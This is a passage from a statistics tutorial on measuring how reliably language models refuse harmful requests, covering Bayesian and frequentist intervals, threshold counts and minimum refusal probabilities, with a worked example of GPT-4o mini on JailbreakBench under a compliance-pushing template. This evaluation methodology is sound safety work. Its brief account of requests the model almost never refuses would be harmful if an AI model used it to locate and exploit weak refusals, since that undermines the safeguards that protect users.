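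Broadwater's conference paper on the same method supports this suspicion. It reports that, with three generations per prompt, roughly 7% to 11% of responses failed for three of the models and 31.9% failed for the fourth. A short test evidently revealed a large difference in average failure rates.

### Run the benchmark twice to see how much it varies

A tester who has only a single-run score can measure its stability at the cost of one more run. The second run should use the same settings and fresh random seeds. The two labels for prompt $m$ differ with probability $2\theta_m(1-\theta_m)$, which is twice that prompt's term in the variance formula. If a share $D$ of the $M$ prompts change label, the estimated standard deviation of a single-run score is therefore

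$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2M}}$$

With 100 prompts, four changed labels imply that the score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and ten imply about 2.2. If the tester only needs the average and can tolerate that variation, there is little reason to generate more responses per prompt. When very few labels change, the estimate of the standard deviation is rough, and seeing no changes does not prove that the score never varies.

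Two generations are still far too few to judge an individual prompt. The leaky model refuses both times on about 96% of its prompts, so nearly all of them look perfectly reliable. Even a prompt with a refusal probability of 0.5 gets two refusals a quarter of the time.

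## Put an interval on one prompt's refusal probability

Suppose a tester generates ten responses to one harmful request and the model refuses every time. The observed refusal rate is 100%, but this is weak evidence that the model always refuses. A model that complies once in 20 attempts on average would still refuse ten times in a row about 60% of the time. The tester needs a range of refusal probabilities compatible with the ten labels. Since there is only one prompt, we drop the subscript and write $\theta$ for its refusal probability.

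### Update a Beta prior with the counts

Bayes' rule needs a prior that covers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. The Beta distribution is a smooth curve over that range with two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$. The height of the curve at $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, all values of $\theta$ are equally likely. Raising $a$ moves the distribution toward 1, raising $b$ moves it toward 0, and raising both makes it narrower. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$.

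If the model refuses $r$ of $n$ generations, the binomial probability of that count is proportional to $\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r}$. (The number of possible orders does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out.) Multiplying the prior by this probability gives

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1} \times \theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r} = \theta^{a+r-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-r-1}$$

which is the curve of a Beta$(a+r,\ b+n-r)$ distribution. So the whole update consists of adding the refusals to $a$ and the non-refusals to $b$. Statisticians call the Beta prior conjugate to the binomial, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior.

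The posterior is the same whether the tester updates after each generation or all at once. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, five refusals give Beta(6, 1) and five more give Beta(11, 1), the same as ten refusals in one batch.

Kher and colleagues apply this update to each prompt in a benchmark separately. They treat win probabilities the same way, with $r$ counting the comparisons in which the judge preferred model A. In Python, the interval takes a few lines:

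```python
from scipy.stats import beta

r, n = 10, 10        # refusals, generations
a, b = 0.5, 0.5      # Jeffreys prior; use 1, 1 for uniform
posterior = beta(a + r, b + n - r)

low, high = posterior.ppf([0.025, 0.975])  # 95% interval
floor = posterior.ppf(0.05)                # one-sided 95% lower limit
```

For ten refusals in ten, `low` is 0.783, `high` is 0.99995 and `floor` is 0.829.

### The prior as pretend observations

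The update only adds counts, so a Beta($a$, $b$) prior has the same effect as having already seen $a$ refusals and $b$ non-refusals. The posterior mean is $(a+r)/(a+b+n)$. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one observation of each kind, so ten refusals in ten responses give a mean of 11/12, or 92%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), adds half an observation of each kind and gives 10.5/11, or 95%.

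To get an interval from ten refusals and no non-refusals, a tester has to choose a value of $b$ above 0, which adds some pretend evidence of non-refusals. With $a$ and $b$ both at 0, the result would be Beta(10, 0), which isn't a proper distribution because all of its probability piles up at exactly 100%.

The two priors differ most when $\theta$ is near 1, the range safety testers care about most. The uniform prior gives a 1% chance that $\theta$ is above 0.99 and a 0.1% chance that it is above 0.999. Under the Jeffreys prior, these chances are 6.4% and 2.0%. The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that gives equivalent priors on any scale, such as probability or odds. A flat prior lacks this property, since a prior that is flat for $\theta$ is not flat for the odds $\theta/(1-\theta)$.

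Kher and colleagues chose the Jeffreys prior for refusals because they weakly expected each prompt's refusal probability to be either very high or very low. For the MT-Bench comparisons they chose the uniform prior because they knew little in advance about which model the judge would prefer. Both choices seem reasonable, but each affects the resulting intervals.

They tested how much the choice of prior matters by estimating how many of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, refuses more than 95% of the time. They used five priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1). With five generations per prompt, the average error differed by about 60 prompts between the best prior and the worst.

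If a model refuses a prompt five times out of five, the posterior probability that $\theta$ exceeds 95% is 26% under the uniform prior, 54% under the Jeffreys prior and 89% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). GPT-4o mini refuses nearly all of these prompts almost every time, so the priors that put the most weight near 0 and 1 give the closest estimates. For a model that refuses many prompts around 90% of the time, the same priors would be overconfident.

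### Ten refusals in ten, and seven in ten

The interval in many introductory textbooks is the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. With $\hat p = r/n$ as the observed rate, its 95% version is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

When the model refuses all ten times, $\hat p$ is 1 and the square root is 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This would mean ten generations are enough to be certain that the model never complies. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in published results on small benchmarks, as well as intervals that extended below 0% or above 100%.

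The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it computes the standard deviation from each candidate value of $\theta$ instead of from the observed rate. It keeps every $\theta$ for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard deviations. When $\hat p$ is 1, the lower limit satisfies

$$1-\theta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{10}}$$

Squaring both sides and dividing by $1-\theta$ gives $1-\theta = 0.384\,\theta$, so the limit is 1/1.384, or 72%.

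The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the value of $\theta$ at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance. Here $\theta^{10} = 0.025$, so the lower limit is 69%.

For the uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(11, 1), and the probability that $\theta$ lies below $x$ is $x^{11}$. Setting $x^{11}$ to 0.025 and 0.975 gives limits of 72% and 99.8%. The Jeffreys posterior, Beta(10.5, 0.5), has no such simple formula, and the code gives limits of 78% and 99.995%.

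| 95% interval | 10 refusals in 10 | 7 refusals in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | 100% to 100% | 42% to 98% |
| Wilson | 72% to 100% | 40% to 89% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 69% to 100% | 35% to 93% |
| Uniform prior | 72% to 99.8% | 39% to 89% |
| Jeffreys prior | 78% to 99.995% | 39% to 91% |

With seven refusals in ten, the methods agree much better. The two Bayesian intervals are almost the same, because three observed non-refusals outweigh one imaginary non-refusal from the prior. The Wald interval still differs most, because it is symmetric around 70% and so extends too high. All five intervals are about 50 percentage points wide or more, because you can learn little from ten generations about a prompt that the model sometimes fails to refuse.

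The Clopper-Pearson limits are also quantiles of Beta distributions. The lower limit matches the Bayesian limit under a Beta(0, 1) prior, which adds one pretend non-refusal to the data. The upper limit matches the one under a Beta(1, 0) prior, which adds one pretend refusal instead. The first prior lowers the lower limit and the second raises the upper limit, so the interval is wider than the Bayesian interval from either prior alone.

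### Where the interval should end when every answer is a refusal

The Bayesian intervals in the table exclude 100% even when the model refused every time, because they are equal-tailed, meaning that 2.5% of the posterior probability lies below the interval and 2.5% lies above it. After ten refusals in ten, the posterior curve is highest at 100%, so the upper 2.5% that the interval leaves out contains the most plausible values.

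The interval excludes a refusal probability of 100% because of how it is constructed, so the exclusion isn't evidence that the model sometimes complies. The true probability can be exactly 100%, for instance when nucleus sampling discards every token that could start a compliant answer. A smooth Beta prior assigns zero probability to exactly 100%, so the posterior does too.

A highest-density interval avoids the problem by including the values where the posterior curve is highest. Here the curve rises up to 100%, so the interval covers the top 95% of the posterior, and its lower end is the same as a one-sided 95% lower limit. The interval runs from 76% to 100% under the uniform prior and from 83% to 100% under the Jeffreys prior.

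The choice between highest-density and equal-tailed intervals hardly matters when results are mixed. After seven refusals in ten, the highest-density interval under the uniform prior runs from 41% to 91%, and the equal-tailed one from 39% to 89%. The equal-tailed interval is then more convenient because its limits convert directly to other scales. Converting its limits for $\theta$ to odds of refusal gives 0.64 to 8.1, which is also the equal-tailed interval for the odds. A highest-density interval has to be recomputed for each scale.

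A one-sided limit is the natural choice when an error matters in only one direction. Someone deciding whether a model is fit for release wants to know how low the refusal probability could plausibly be, so an upper limit is of little use. A tester who prefers two-sided intervals throughout can move the upper limit to 100% whenever all the answers are refusals. The resulting interval, such as 78% to 100%, holds 97.5% of the posterior probability instead of 95%.

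### How often the intervals contain the true value

Bowyer and colleagues also included the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals in their coverage simulation. They generated 200 artificial data sets for each combination of 100 true scores and four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They then built intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. Repeating the simulation five times with new random numbers changed the coverage by about a tenth of a percentage point.

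The results also apply to repeated generations for one prompt, because each label is again 1 with probability $\theta$. Nominal 95% Wald intervals had 92.5% coverage at 100 labels and did worse on smaller data sets. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed labels, also did poorly. Wilson intervals did about as well as the Bayesian ones, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

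When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true scores from narrower distributions but kept the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though less so with more data. For an analyst, an interval that is too wide is less harmful than one that is too narrow.

More data does not reliably fix the Wald interval's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated this coverage exactly in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) and found that it fluctuates erratically. Even with 100 observations, the 95% interval covers a true probability of 0.106 in 95.2% of studies but 0.107 in only 91.1%.

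Brown and colleagues' example of a rare event is more worrying for safety testing. If a model fails to refuse 0.5% of the time, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 generations, then drops to 79.2% at 592. At 592 generations, the interval from a single failure ends just below 0.5%, so every test with exactly one failure misses the true rate. For 40 or fewer observations, they recommend either the Wilson or the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval.

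Good average coverage does not guarantee good coverage at high refusal probabilities. Bowyer and colleagues used true scores that were spread over the whole range or centred well below 100%, and the highest value they tested on its own was 95%. Many harmful prompts have refusal probabilities above 95%. The binomial formula gives the exact coverage of each 95% interval for ten generations from such a prompt.

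| True refusal probability | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | 40% | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| Wilson | 91% | 98% | 90% | 99% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% | 99.6% | 99% |
| Uniform prior, equal-tailed | 91% | 82% | 90% | 0% |
| Jeffreys prior, equal-tailed | 99% | 98% | 90% | 99% |

The Wald interval fails badly because these prompts usually give ten refusals in ten, and the interval then contains only 100%, which is not the true value. The uniform prior's interval has 0% coverage when the true value is 99.9% because its upper limit after ten generations is never above 99.8%. Moving the upper limit to 100% after ten refusals raises that coverage to 99%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider, but it is the only one with at least 95% coverage whatever the true value.

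Except for the Wald interval, the intervals in this table that miss the true value all lie entirely below it, so they err on the side of caution. The dangerous error is a lower limit that is too high, which happens when a prompt's true refusal probability is lower than its sample suggests. A prompt with a refusal probability just under 83% produces ten refusals in ten about 15% of the time, and each time the one-sided Jeffreys limit of 83% would be wrong. The same error happens 6.6% of the time for a prompt just under the uniform prior's limit of 76%, and 5% of the time for one just under Clopper-Pearson's one-sided limit of 74%.

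The Jeffreys limit is correct for someone who holds the Jeffreys prior, under which refusal probabilities around 80% are fairly uncommon. But a tester who has to defend a claim about one prompt to a sceptical reader is better off with the uniform prior or Clopper-Pearson, though these give a limit several points lower.

### What a Bayesian interval adds to Wilson's

The Wilson interval performs about as well as the Bayesian one, needs no prior and has a one-line formula. Bowyer and colleagues agree that a good frequentist method does as well as a Bayesian one for a single model and independent questions. Wilson is a good choice for anyone who only needs an interval for one prompt.

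Frequentist bounds can also be computed for each prompt in a benchmark. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) generated 1,024 responses per prompt and bounded the probability of a harmful answer with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit. If $S$ of $n$ answers are harmful, the upper bound is the 99% quantile of a Beta$(S+1,\ n-S)$ distribution. With no harmful answers in 1,024, the bound is 0.45%. A uniform prior gives almost exactly the same figure, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.32%.

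They applied the bound to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and three small open models. The bounds from sampled answers showed that none of the models was robust, although greedy decoding generally made them look robust. They also tested a model whose developers had tried to make it forget the Harry Potter books. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%, even though greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone. Too little data can also produce a high bound, but that is not the explanation here, because with 1,024 generations the bound passes 10% only when nearly 8% of the answers are correct.

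The 99% guarantee applies to each prompt on its own. Across 100 prompts, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 63%. To be 99% sure of all 100 bounds at once, a tester could allow each one an error rate of 0.01%. For a prompt with no harmful answers, this doubles the bound to 0.90%.

The Bayesian form is useful when the tester wants more than a range, because the posterior distribution gives the probability of any statement about $\theta$. After ten refusals in ten, the probability that the model refuses the prompt more than 90% of the time is 69% under the uniform prior and 86% under the Jeffreys prior. A Wilson interval, like any confidence interval, does not provide such probabilities.

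Posteriors for separate prompts also combine easily into a distribution for an average, a minimum or a difference between models. The Bayesian approach extends to data with more structure, such as clustered prompts, for which Bowyer and colleagues found no ready-made frequentist interval that worked well.

Another advantage is that the calculation depends only on the counts. Kher and colleagues point out that the posterior stays valid if the tester looks at the results so far and then decides whether to continue, whereas Scholten and colleagues' bounds assume a number of generations fixed in advance. ("Valid" here means that the posterior is still the correct one given the model and prior. Its coverage can change when the tester stops on the basis of the results.)

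### Predict the next requests

Users and attackers can repeat a request, so a tester may want the chance that the model will refuse it the next $k$ times. If $\theta$ were known, this would be $\theta^k$. With a Beta$(A, B)$ posterior, where $A = a+r$ and $B = b+n-r$, the tester has to average $\theta^k$ over the posterior. The result is

$$P(\text{next } k \text{ all refusals}) = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{A+i}{A+B+i}$$

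The formula follows from updating the posterior after each generation. The next answer is a refusal with probability $A/(A+B)$, the posterior mean. If it is a refusal, $A$ rises by 1, so the following answer is a refusal with probability $(A+1)/(A+B+1)$, and so on.

After ten refusals in ten, the uniform prior gives

$$\frac{11}{12}\times\frac{12}{13}\times\dots\times\frac{60}{61} = \frac{11}{61}$$

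for the next 50 requests. That is an 18% chance of 50 more refusals and an 82% chance of at least one failure. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of at least one failure is 59%.

Treating the posterior mean as the true value overstates the chance of a failure. With $\theta$ fixed at 11/12, the chance of at least one failure in 50 requests would be 99%. Averaging over the posterior gives 82%, because the posterior includes values of $\theta$ very close to 1, at which 50 more refusals would be unsurprising.

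Both priors give zero probability to a model that always refuses. Suppose a third tester thinks there is a 50% chance that $\theta$ is exactly 1, perhaps because the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, and otherwise has a uniform prior. Ten refusals in ten are certain if the model always refuses, and have probability 1/11 under the uniform prior. After seeing them, the tester gives a probability of 11/12 to the model always refusing and 1/12 to it sometimes complying.

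| Chance of at least one failure in the next | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Half on "always refuses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 8% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 10 requests | 48% | 29% | 4% |
| 50 requests | 82% | 59% | 7% |
| 1,000 requests | 99% | 90% | 8% |

All three columns use the same ten refusals, but their predictions for 50 requests range from 7% to 82%, and nothing in the data favors one over another. Any claim about rare failures based on a short run of refusals depends mostly on the prior.

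More testing lowers the predictions under both Beta priors but doesn't bring their ratio closer to 1. After 1,000 refusals in 1,000 requests, the chance of at least one failure in the next 50 is 4.8% under the uniform prior and 2.4% under the Jeffreys prior. The ratio persists because, after $n$ refusals in $n$ requests, the chance that the next answer is a failure is $b/(a+b+n)$, where $b$ is the prior's count of pretend failures, and the uniform prior has twice as many as the Jeffreys prior. The difference between 4.8% and 2.4% may not matter to the decision at hand, while one between 82% and 59% might.

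Observed failures reduce the disagreement between the priors much faster. After seven refusals in ten, the chance of at least one failure in the next five requests is 82% under the uniform prior and 80% under the Jeffreys prior. These figures assume the same wording and sampling settings as in the test. A rephrased request is a different prompt with its own refusal probability.

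## Combine the prompts into a refusal rate for the benchmark

A tester who updates a Beta prior for each prompt in a 100-prompt benchmark gets 100 posterior distributions. These are too many to read individually, so the tester has to reduce them to one or two numbers for the whole benchmark. Each prior slightly influences its posterior, and on a large benchmark these small influences can together outweigh the data.

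### What the mean, the threshold count and the minimum measure

Longjohn and colleagues use three summaries. The mean, $W_{\text{mean}}$, is the refusal rate defined earlier, which is the chance that the model refuses a prompt picked at random from the benchmark.

The threshold count is the number of prompts whose refusal probability exceeds a chosen level $\nu$:

$$W_{>\nu} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} I(\theta_m > \nu)$$

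Here $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Longjohn and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.95 for refusals, so the count is the number of prompts the model refuses reliably.

The minimum, $W_{\min}$, is the smallest refusal probability. It matters most when an attacker can choose the request, since the attacker will look for the one the model is least likely to refuse.

| Model | Mean | Prompts above 95% | Minimum |
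|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky (refuses each of 100 prompts 98% of the time) | 98% | 100 | 98% |
| Patchy (always refuses 98 prompts, never the other two) | 98% | 98 | 0% |
| Refuses each of 100 prompts 94% of the time | 94% | 0 | 94% |

The leaky model and the model in the last row differ by only four points on every prompt, yet the threshold count falls from 100 to 0. If many prompts have refusal probabilities close to the threshold, a small change to the model or the threshold can change the count a lot, so it's worth computing the count at two or three thresholds before relying on one.

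### The mean has a simple formula

With $r_m$ refusals in $n_m$ generations, the posterior for prompt $m$ is Beta$(A_m, B_m)$, where $A_m = a + r_m$ and $B_m = b + n_m - r_m$. The model treats the prompts as independent, so the mean and variance of $W_{\text{mean}}$ follow directly from those of the separate posteriors:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{\text{mean}}] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{A_m}{A_m+B_m}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[W_{\text{mean}}] = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_m \frac{A_m B_m}{(A_m+B_m)^2(A_m+B_m+1)}$$

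Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of these formulas in *Don't Pass@k*. They note that the posterior of the mean is close to normal when there are many prompts, so a 95% interval is the posterior mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Longjohn and colleagues instead approximated the distribution with 10,000 random draws, but the formula gives nearly the same interval without simulation.

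If every prompt gets the same number of generations $n$, the posterior mean simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{\text{mean}}] = \frac{a + n\bar p}{a+b+n}$$

where $\bar p$ is the share of all labels that are refusals. This rises steadily with $\bar p$. Ranking several models by their posterior means therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their plain averages, a result that Hariri and colleagues prove for uniform priors in their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

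The proof assumes the same number of generations for every model. Suppose one model refuses 95% of the time with 10 generations per prompt and another refuses 94% of the time with 50. Under uniform priors, their posterior means are 87.5% and 92.3%. The order reverses because the prior pulls the estimate with less data further toward 50%.

Hariri and colleagues wanted a replacement for Pass@k, a popular score in mathematics and programming that estimates the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. They ran language models 80 times on each question from four mathematics contests and found that ranking by the average stabilized after fewer attempts than ranking by Pass@k. But their reference ranking was the average over all 80 attempts, so the comparison favored the average. Safety testers may also care about results over repeated attempts, because these distinguish the leaky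 model from the patchy one, which the mean does not do.

Their formula also covers labels with more than two values. It then uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the Beta, and gives each value a weight. Larsen's copyright request, for example, produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers. A uniform prior adds one pretend answer of each kind, for totals of 11, 8 and 4 out of 23. If a refusal is worth 1, a partial answer 0.5 and a full answer 0, the expected score is (11 + 4)/23, or 65%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The tester no longer has to count a partial answer as either a refusal or a failure, but does have to justify the weight of 0.5.

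### The threshold count follows a Poisson binomial distribution

Each prompt's posterior gives a probability that its $\theta_m$ exceeds the threshold. For a threshold of 95%, a Jeffreys prior and 50 generations, these probabilities are:

| Refusals in 50 | Probability that θ exceeds 95% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 49 | 84% |
| 48 | 59% |
| 47 | 34% |
| 46 | 16% |

The threshold count is therefore like the number of heads from $M$ coins, each with its own bias. Its distribution is called the Poisson binomial, which becomes the ordinary binomial when all the coins have the same bias. If $p_m$ is the probability for prompt $m$, the count has mean $\sum p_m$ and variance $\sum p_m(1-p_m)$. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) reviews its properties, including that the most probable count is always within 1 of the mean.

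A computer can build the exact distribution by adding one prompt at a time. After a new prompt with probability $p$, the chance of a count of $k$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(k) = p\,P_{\text{old}}(k-1) + (1-p)\,P_{\text{old}}(k)$$

because either the new prompt exceeds the threshold and the others supply $k-1$, or it doesn't and the others supply all $k$.

Suppose three prompts have 50, 49 and 47 refusals in 50, and we want to count the prompts whose true refusal rate is above 95%. For the first two prompts, the count is 2 with probability 0.977 × 0.836, or 82%, and 1 with probability 18%. The third prompt has a 34% probability of being above 95%. Including it gives probabilities of 28% for a count of 3, 60% for 2, 12% for 1 and 0.2% for 0. The expected count is 2.15, close to the 2 prompts with observed refusal rates above 95%, but the posterior also shows how uncertain the count is.

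### The minimum by simulation

The minimum has no convenient formula for its mean or variance, so Longjohn and colleagues simulate it. They draw one random value from each prompt's posterior, record the smallest, and repeat this 10,000 times. The recorded values approximate the posterior of $W_{\min}$. This Monte Carlo method also works for any other summary.

For a single probability there is an exact shortcut. The minimum is above $x$ only if every prompt is above $x$, so

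$$P(W_{\min} \le x) = 1 - \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\theta_m > x)$$

The following code computes all three summaries for a benchmark of 100 prompts with ten refusals in ten on each.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta

r, n = np.full(100, 10), 10        # refusals, generations per prompt
A, B = 0.5 + r, 0.5 + n - r        # Jeffreys posteriors

mean = (A / (A + B)).mean()
var = A * B / ((A + B)**2 * (A + B + 1))
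sd = np.sqrt(var.sum()) / len(r)

count = np.array([1.0])            # count[k] = P(k prompts above 95%)
for p in beta.sf(0.95, A, B):
    count = np.convolve(count, [1 - p, p])

draws = np.random.default_rng(0).beta(A, B, size=(10_000, len(r)))
minimum = draws.min(axis=1)
```

### GPT-4o mini on JailbreakBench

Longjohn and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o mini and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They placed each request in a template meant to push the model toward complying, so the results describe the model under a mild attack and may not hold for the plain requests. They sampled at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and used Jeffreys priors. They counted answers containing direct refusal phrases as refusals and checked the rest by hand.

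Under greedy decoding, the model refused 98 of the 100 prompts. With 50 sampled generations per prompt, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94. With 10 generations per prompt, the posterior shifted toward smaller counts. The posterior for the lowest refusal probability among the prompts was concentrated near zero. In the extended version of the paper, Kher and colleagues report a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one prompt less than 2% of the time.

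The result for the minimum is convincing because the prior could not have produced it. If the model had refused every prompt 50 times out of 50, the posterior probability of a minimum below 2% would be almost zero. A single prompt with no refusals in 50 generations raises it to 85%. So there is at least one request that the model almost never refuses when it is placed in this template.

### Whether a single run overstates reliability

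Longjohn and colleagues interpret the difference between 98 and 94 as four additional prompts with a refusal probability of 95% or less. Kher and colleagues conclude more broadly that a single run can overstate how reliable a model is. It can, but the comparison of 98 with 94 is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

One problem is that the two numbers measure different things. The number of refusals in a single sampled run estimates $M$ times the mean, which can be above or below the threshold count. For the leaky model, a single run produces about 98 refusals and the threshold count is 100, so the run understates the count. For the model that refuses every prompt 94% of the time, the run overstates it. Neither run is misleading about the refusal rate. (The 98 in this case also came from greedy decoding, which need not match the average of sampled runs.)

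The prior also lowers the estimated count. Even after 50 refusals in 50 samples, the posterior probability that a prompt's refusal rate exceeds 95% is only 97.7%. If the model always refused 98 of the prompts and never refused the other two, the expected count would be 98 × 0.977, or about 96, which would also be the most probable count. The posterior probability of a count of 94 or fewer would be 19%. About half of the gap between 98 and 94 could therefore appear even if the greedy run had identified the reliable prompts perfectly.

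This effect is much larger with fewer generations. The next table shows the expected threshold count for a model that refuses all 100 prompts every time.

| Generations per prompt | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior only) | 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 28 |
| 5 | 26 | 54 |
| 10 | 43 | 69 |
| 20 | 66 | 85 |
| 50 | 93 | 98 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 |

With ten generations and Jeffreys priors, the expected count cannot exceed 69, whatever the results. Longjohn and colleagues give this as the reason for the low counts at ten generations, and they found the same slow climb in a simulation where all 100 prompts had a refusal probability of 0.999999. When the refusal probabilities were all close to 0, their estimates settled quickly. With a threshold of 95%, one non-refusal is far more informative than one refusal. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, a refusal raises the chance that a prompt's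 refusal probability exceeds the threshold from 14% to 28%, while a non-refusal cuts it to 0.5%.

Kher and colleagues also count the prompts whose observed refusal rate is above 95%, which requires no prior. They found 95, three fewer than the 98 refusals in the greedy run. This is better evidence that the model doesn't reliably refuse some of the prompts it refused in the greedy run, although a direct count also has errors. If the leaky model answered each prompt 50 times, about 8 of its 100 prompts would produce three or more non-refusals by chance and so fall below 95%. The count would then be about 92, when the true count is 100.

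There are probably a few prompts that GPT-4o mini refuses under greedy decoding but not reliably under sampling. Three is a reasonable estimate, and the fourth may come only from the prior.

### Small priors add up

Suppose a tester generates one response per prompt, gets 98 refusals in 100, and gives each prompt a uniform prior. Together, the priors add 100 pretend refusals and 100 pretend non-refusals to the 100 real labels. This pulls the posterior mean down from the observed 98% to (98 + 100)/300, or 66%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 71%.

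This conclusion is absurd given 98 refusals in 100. Independent uniform priors on 100 prompts amount to a strong assumption about the average, even though each prior is weak on its own, because high and low values cancel out. Before any data, they put a 95% probability on an average refusal rate between 44% and 56%, whether or not the tester believes that. For Jeffreys priors the range is 43% to 57%.

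Hariri and colleagues offer a conversion that attaches the Bayesian uncertainty to the plain average by multiplying the posterior standard deviation by $(n+2)/n$. This removes the shift toward 50%, but in the example it triples the standard deviation to 7 points. An interval of 98% plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations would then run from 84% to 112%. They criticize older methods for producing intervals that extend past 100%, but their conversion has the same defect with one generation per prompt.

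More generations reduce the shift but may not bring the true value inside the interval. The table gives 95% intervals for the patchy model, whose refusal rate is exactly 98%. The last column gives Clopper-Pearson intervals based on the total number of refusals, regardless of which prompt each label came from.

| Generations per prompt | Uniform priors | Jeffreys priors | Pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
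| 1 | 61% to 71% | 69% to 79% | 93.0% to 99.8% |
| 10 | 88% to 91% | 92% to 95% | 96.9% to 98.8% |
| 50 | 95.8% to 96.5% | 96.8% to 97.3% | 97.6% to 98.4% |

None of the Bayesian intervals contains 98%. For the patchy model, this remains true however many generations the tester adds, because the interval shrinks about as fast as the error. For the leaky model, the error shrinks faster than the interval, but under Jeffreys priors the tester needs about 1,200 generations per prompt to bring the error below one posterior standard deviation.

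By 50 generations, the error under Jeffreys priors is only about one point, which many testers could accept, but it matters when someone uses the interval to test for a small difference. Kher and colleagues found that JailbreakBench's greedy average was above the 95% credible interval for the sampled average. With Jeffreys priors, the interval for the patchy model would also lie below 98%, even though its greedy and sampled averages are identical. The prior-free count suggests some real difference on JailbreakBench, but the interval alone cannot establish it.

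The same priors pull estimates toward 50%, so they barely bias the estimate when the true mean is near 50%. For the MT-Bench comparison, Longjohn and colleagues used uniform priors and 50 generations per prompt, and their interval for the average win probability was 51% to 53%. The prior moves a mean of 52% by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Ten refusals in ten on every prompt

The minimum is even more sensitive than the mean, because a single low value among the prompts determines it. Suppose a model refuses all 100 prompts ten times out of ten. Under the Jeffreys prior, each prompt has a 3.2% chance of a refusal probability below 80%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does is

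$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^{100} \approx 96\%$$

The posterior median of the minimum refusal rate is about 70%. According to this analysis, a model that refused all 1,000 times almost certainly has a prompt on which it fails more than 20% of the time.

The interval for the mean is just as odd. It runs from 94% to 97%, so it excludes 100%. If the refusal rate were 97% or lower, the probability of 1,000 refusals in a row would be less than one in a trillion, however the failures were distributed across the prompts.

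A tester can detect this problem by calculating how likely the data were under the prior. A Jeffreys prior gives ten refusals in ten on one prompt a probability of 17.6%. The probability of the same result on all of 100 independent prompts is $0.176^{100}$, or less than one in $10^{75}$. A prior that makes the observed result practically impossible describes the benchmark poorly, and conclusions that depend on it deserve little trust.

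The weakness of independent priors is that results on one prompt don't affect the estimate for another. If a model refuses each of 99 prompts ten times out of ten, the estimate for the hundredth stays the same, although most people would expect the model to refuse that one too. Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a hierarchical model, which estimates the distribution of refusal probabilities from the benchmark and uses it as the prior for each prompt.

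Assuming that all prompts share one refusal probability, the opposite extreme, would also be a mistake. With 1,000 refusals in 1,000 answers, the Jeffreys prior gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 99.8% for that probability. The limit would apply to every prompt, including the worst one, even though the tester has seen only ten answers to it.

### How far the choice of prior moves the count

Kher and colleagues compared five priors on JailbreakBench, taking 95 as the true threshold count. The average error in that count differed between the best and worst priors by about 60 prompts with five generations per prompt, and by about 65 with two.

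A rough calculation reproduces these figures. Suppose the model always refuses 95 of the prompts and the other five add nothing to the count. The expected counts are then:

| Generations per prompt | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 35 | 78 |
| 5 | 25 | 51 | 85 |
| 50 | 88 | 93 | 95 |

With two generations, the outer columns differ by 64 prompts, and with five they differ by 60, close to what Kher and colleagues found. The data are the same for all three priors, and the prior shifts the estimate for every prompt in the same direction, so the shifts do not cancel. With 50 generations, the difference is about 7 prompts, which is still larger than the four-prompt difference between the greedy run and the posterior mode.

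The Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior does best here, but choosing it after seeing that result would use the data twice. A tester could instead base the prior on results from an older version of the model. Hariri and colleagues simulated this with eight synthetic models on 30 questions, changing each model slightly to create its "new version". When there were few new attempts, adding a few old results made the ranking more accurate. With 16 old attempts per question, the ranking eventually became less accurate than under a uniform prior, because the old results outweighed the new ones. For refusals, an update may also have weakened the safeguards that the old results reflect.

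### Limits that need no prior

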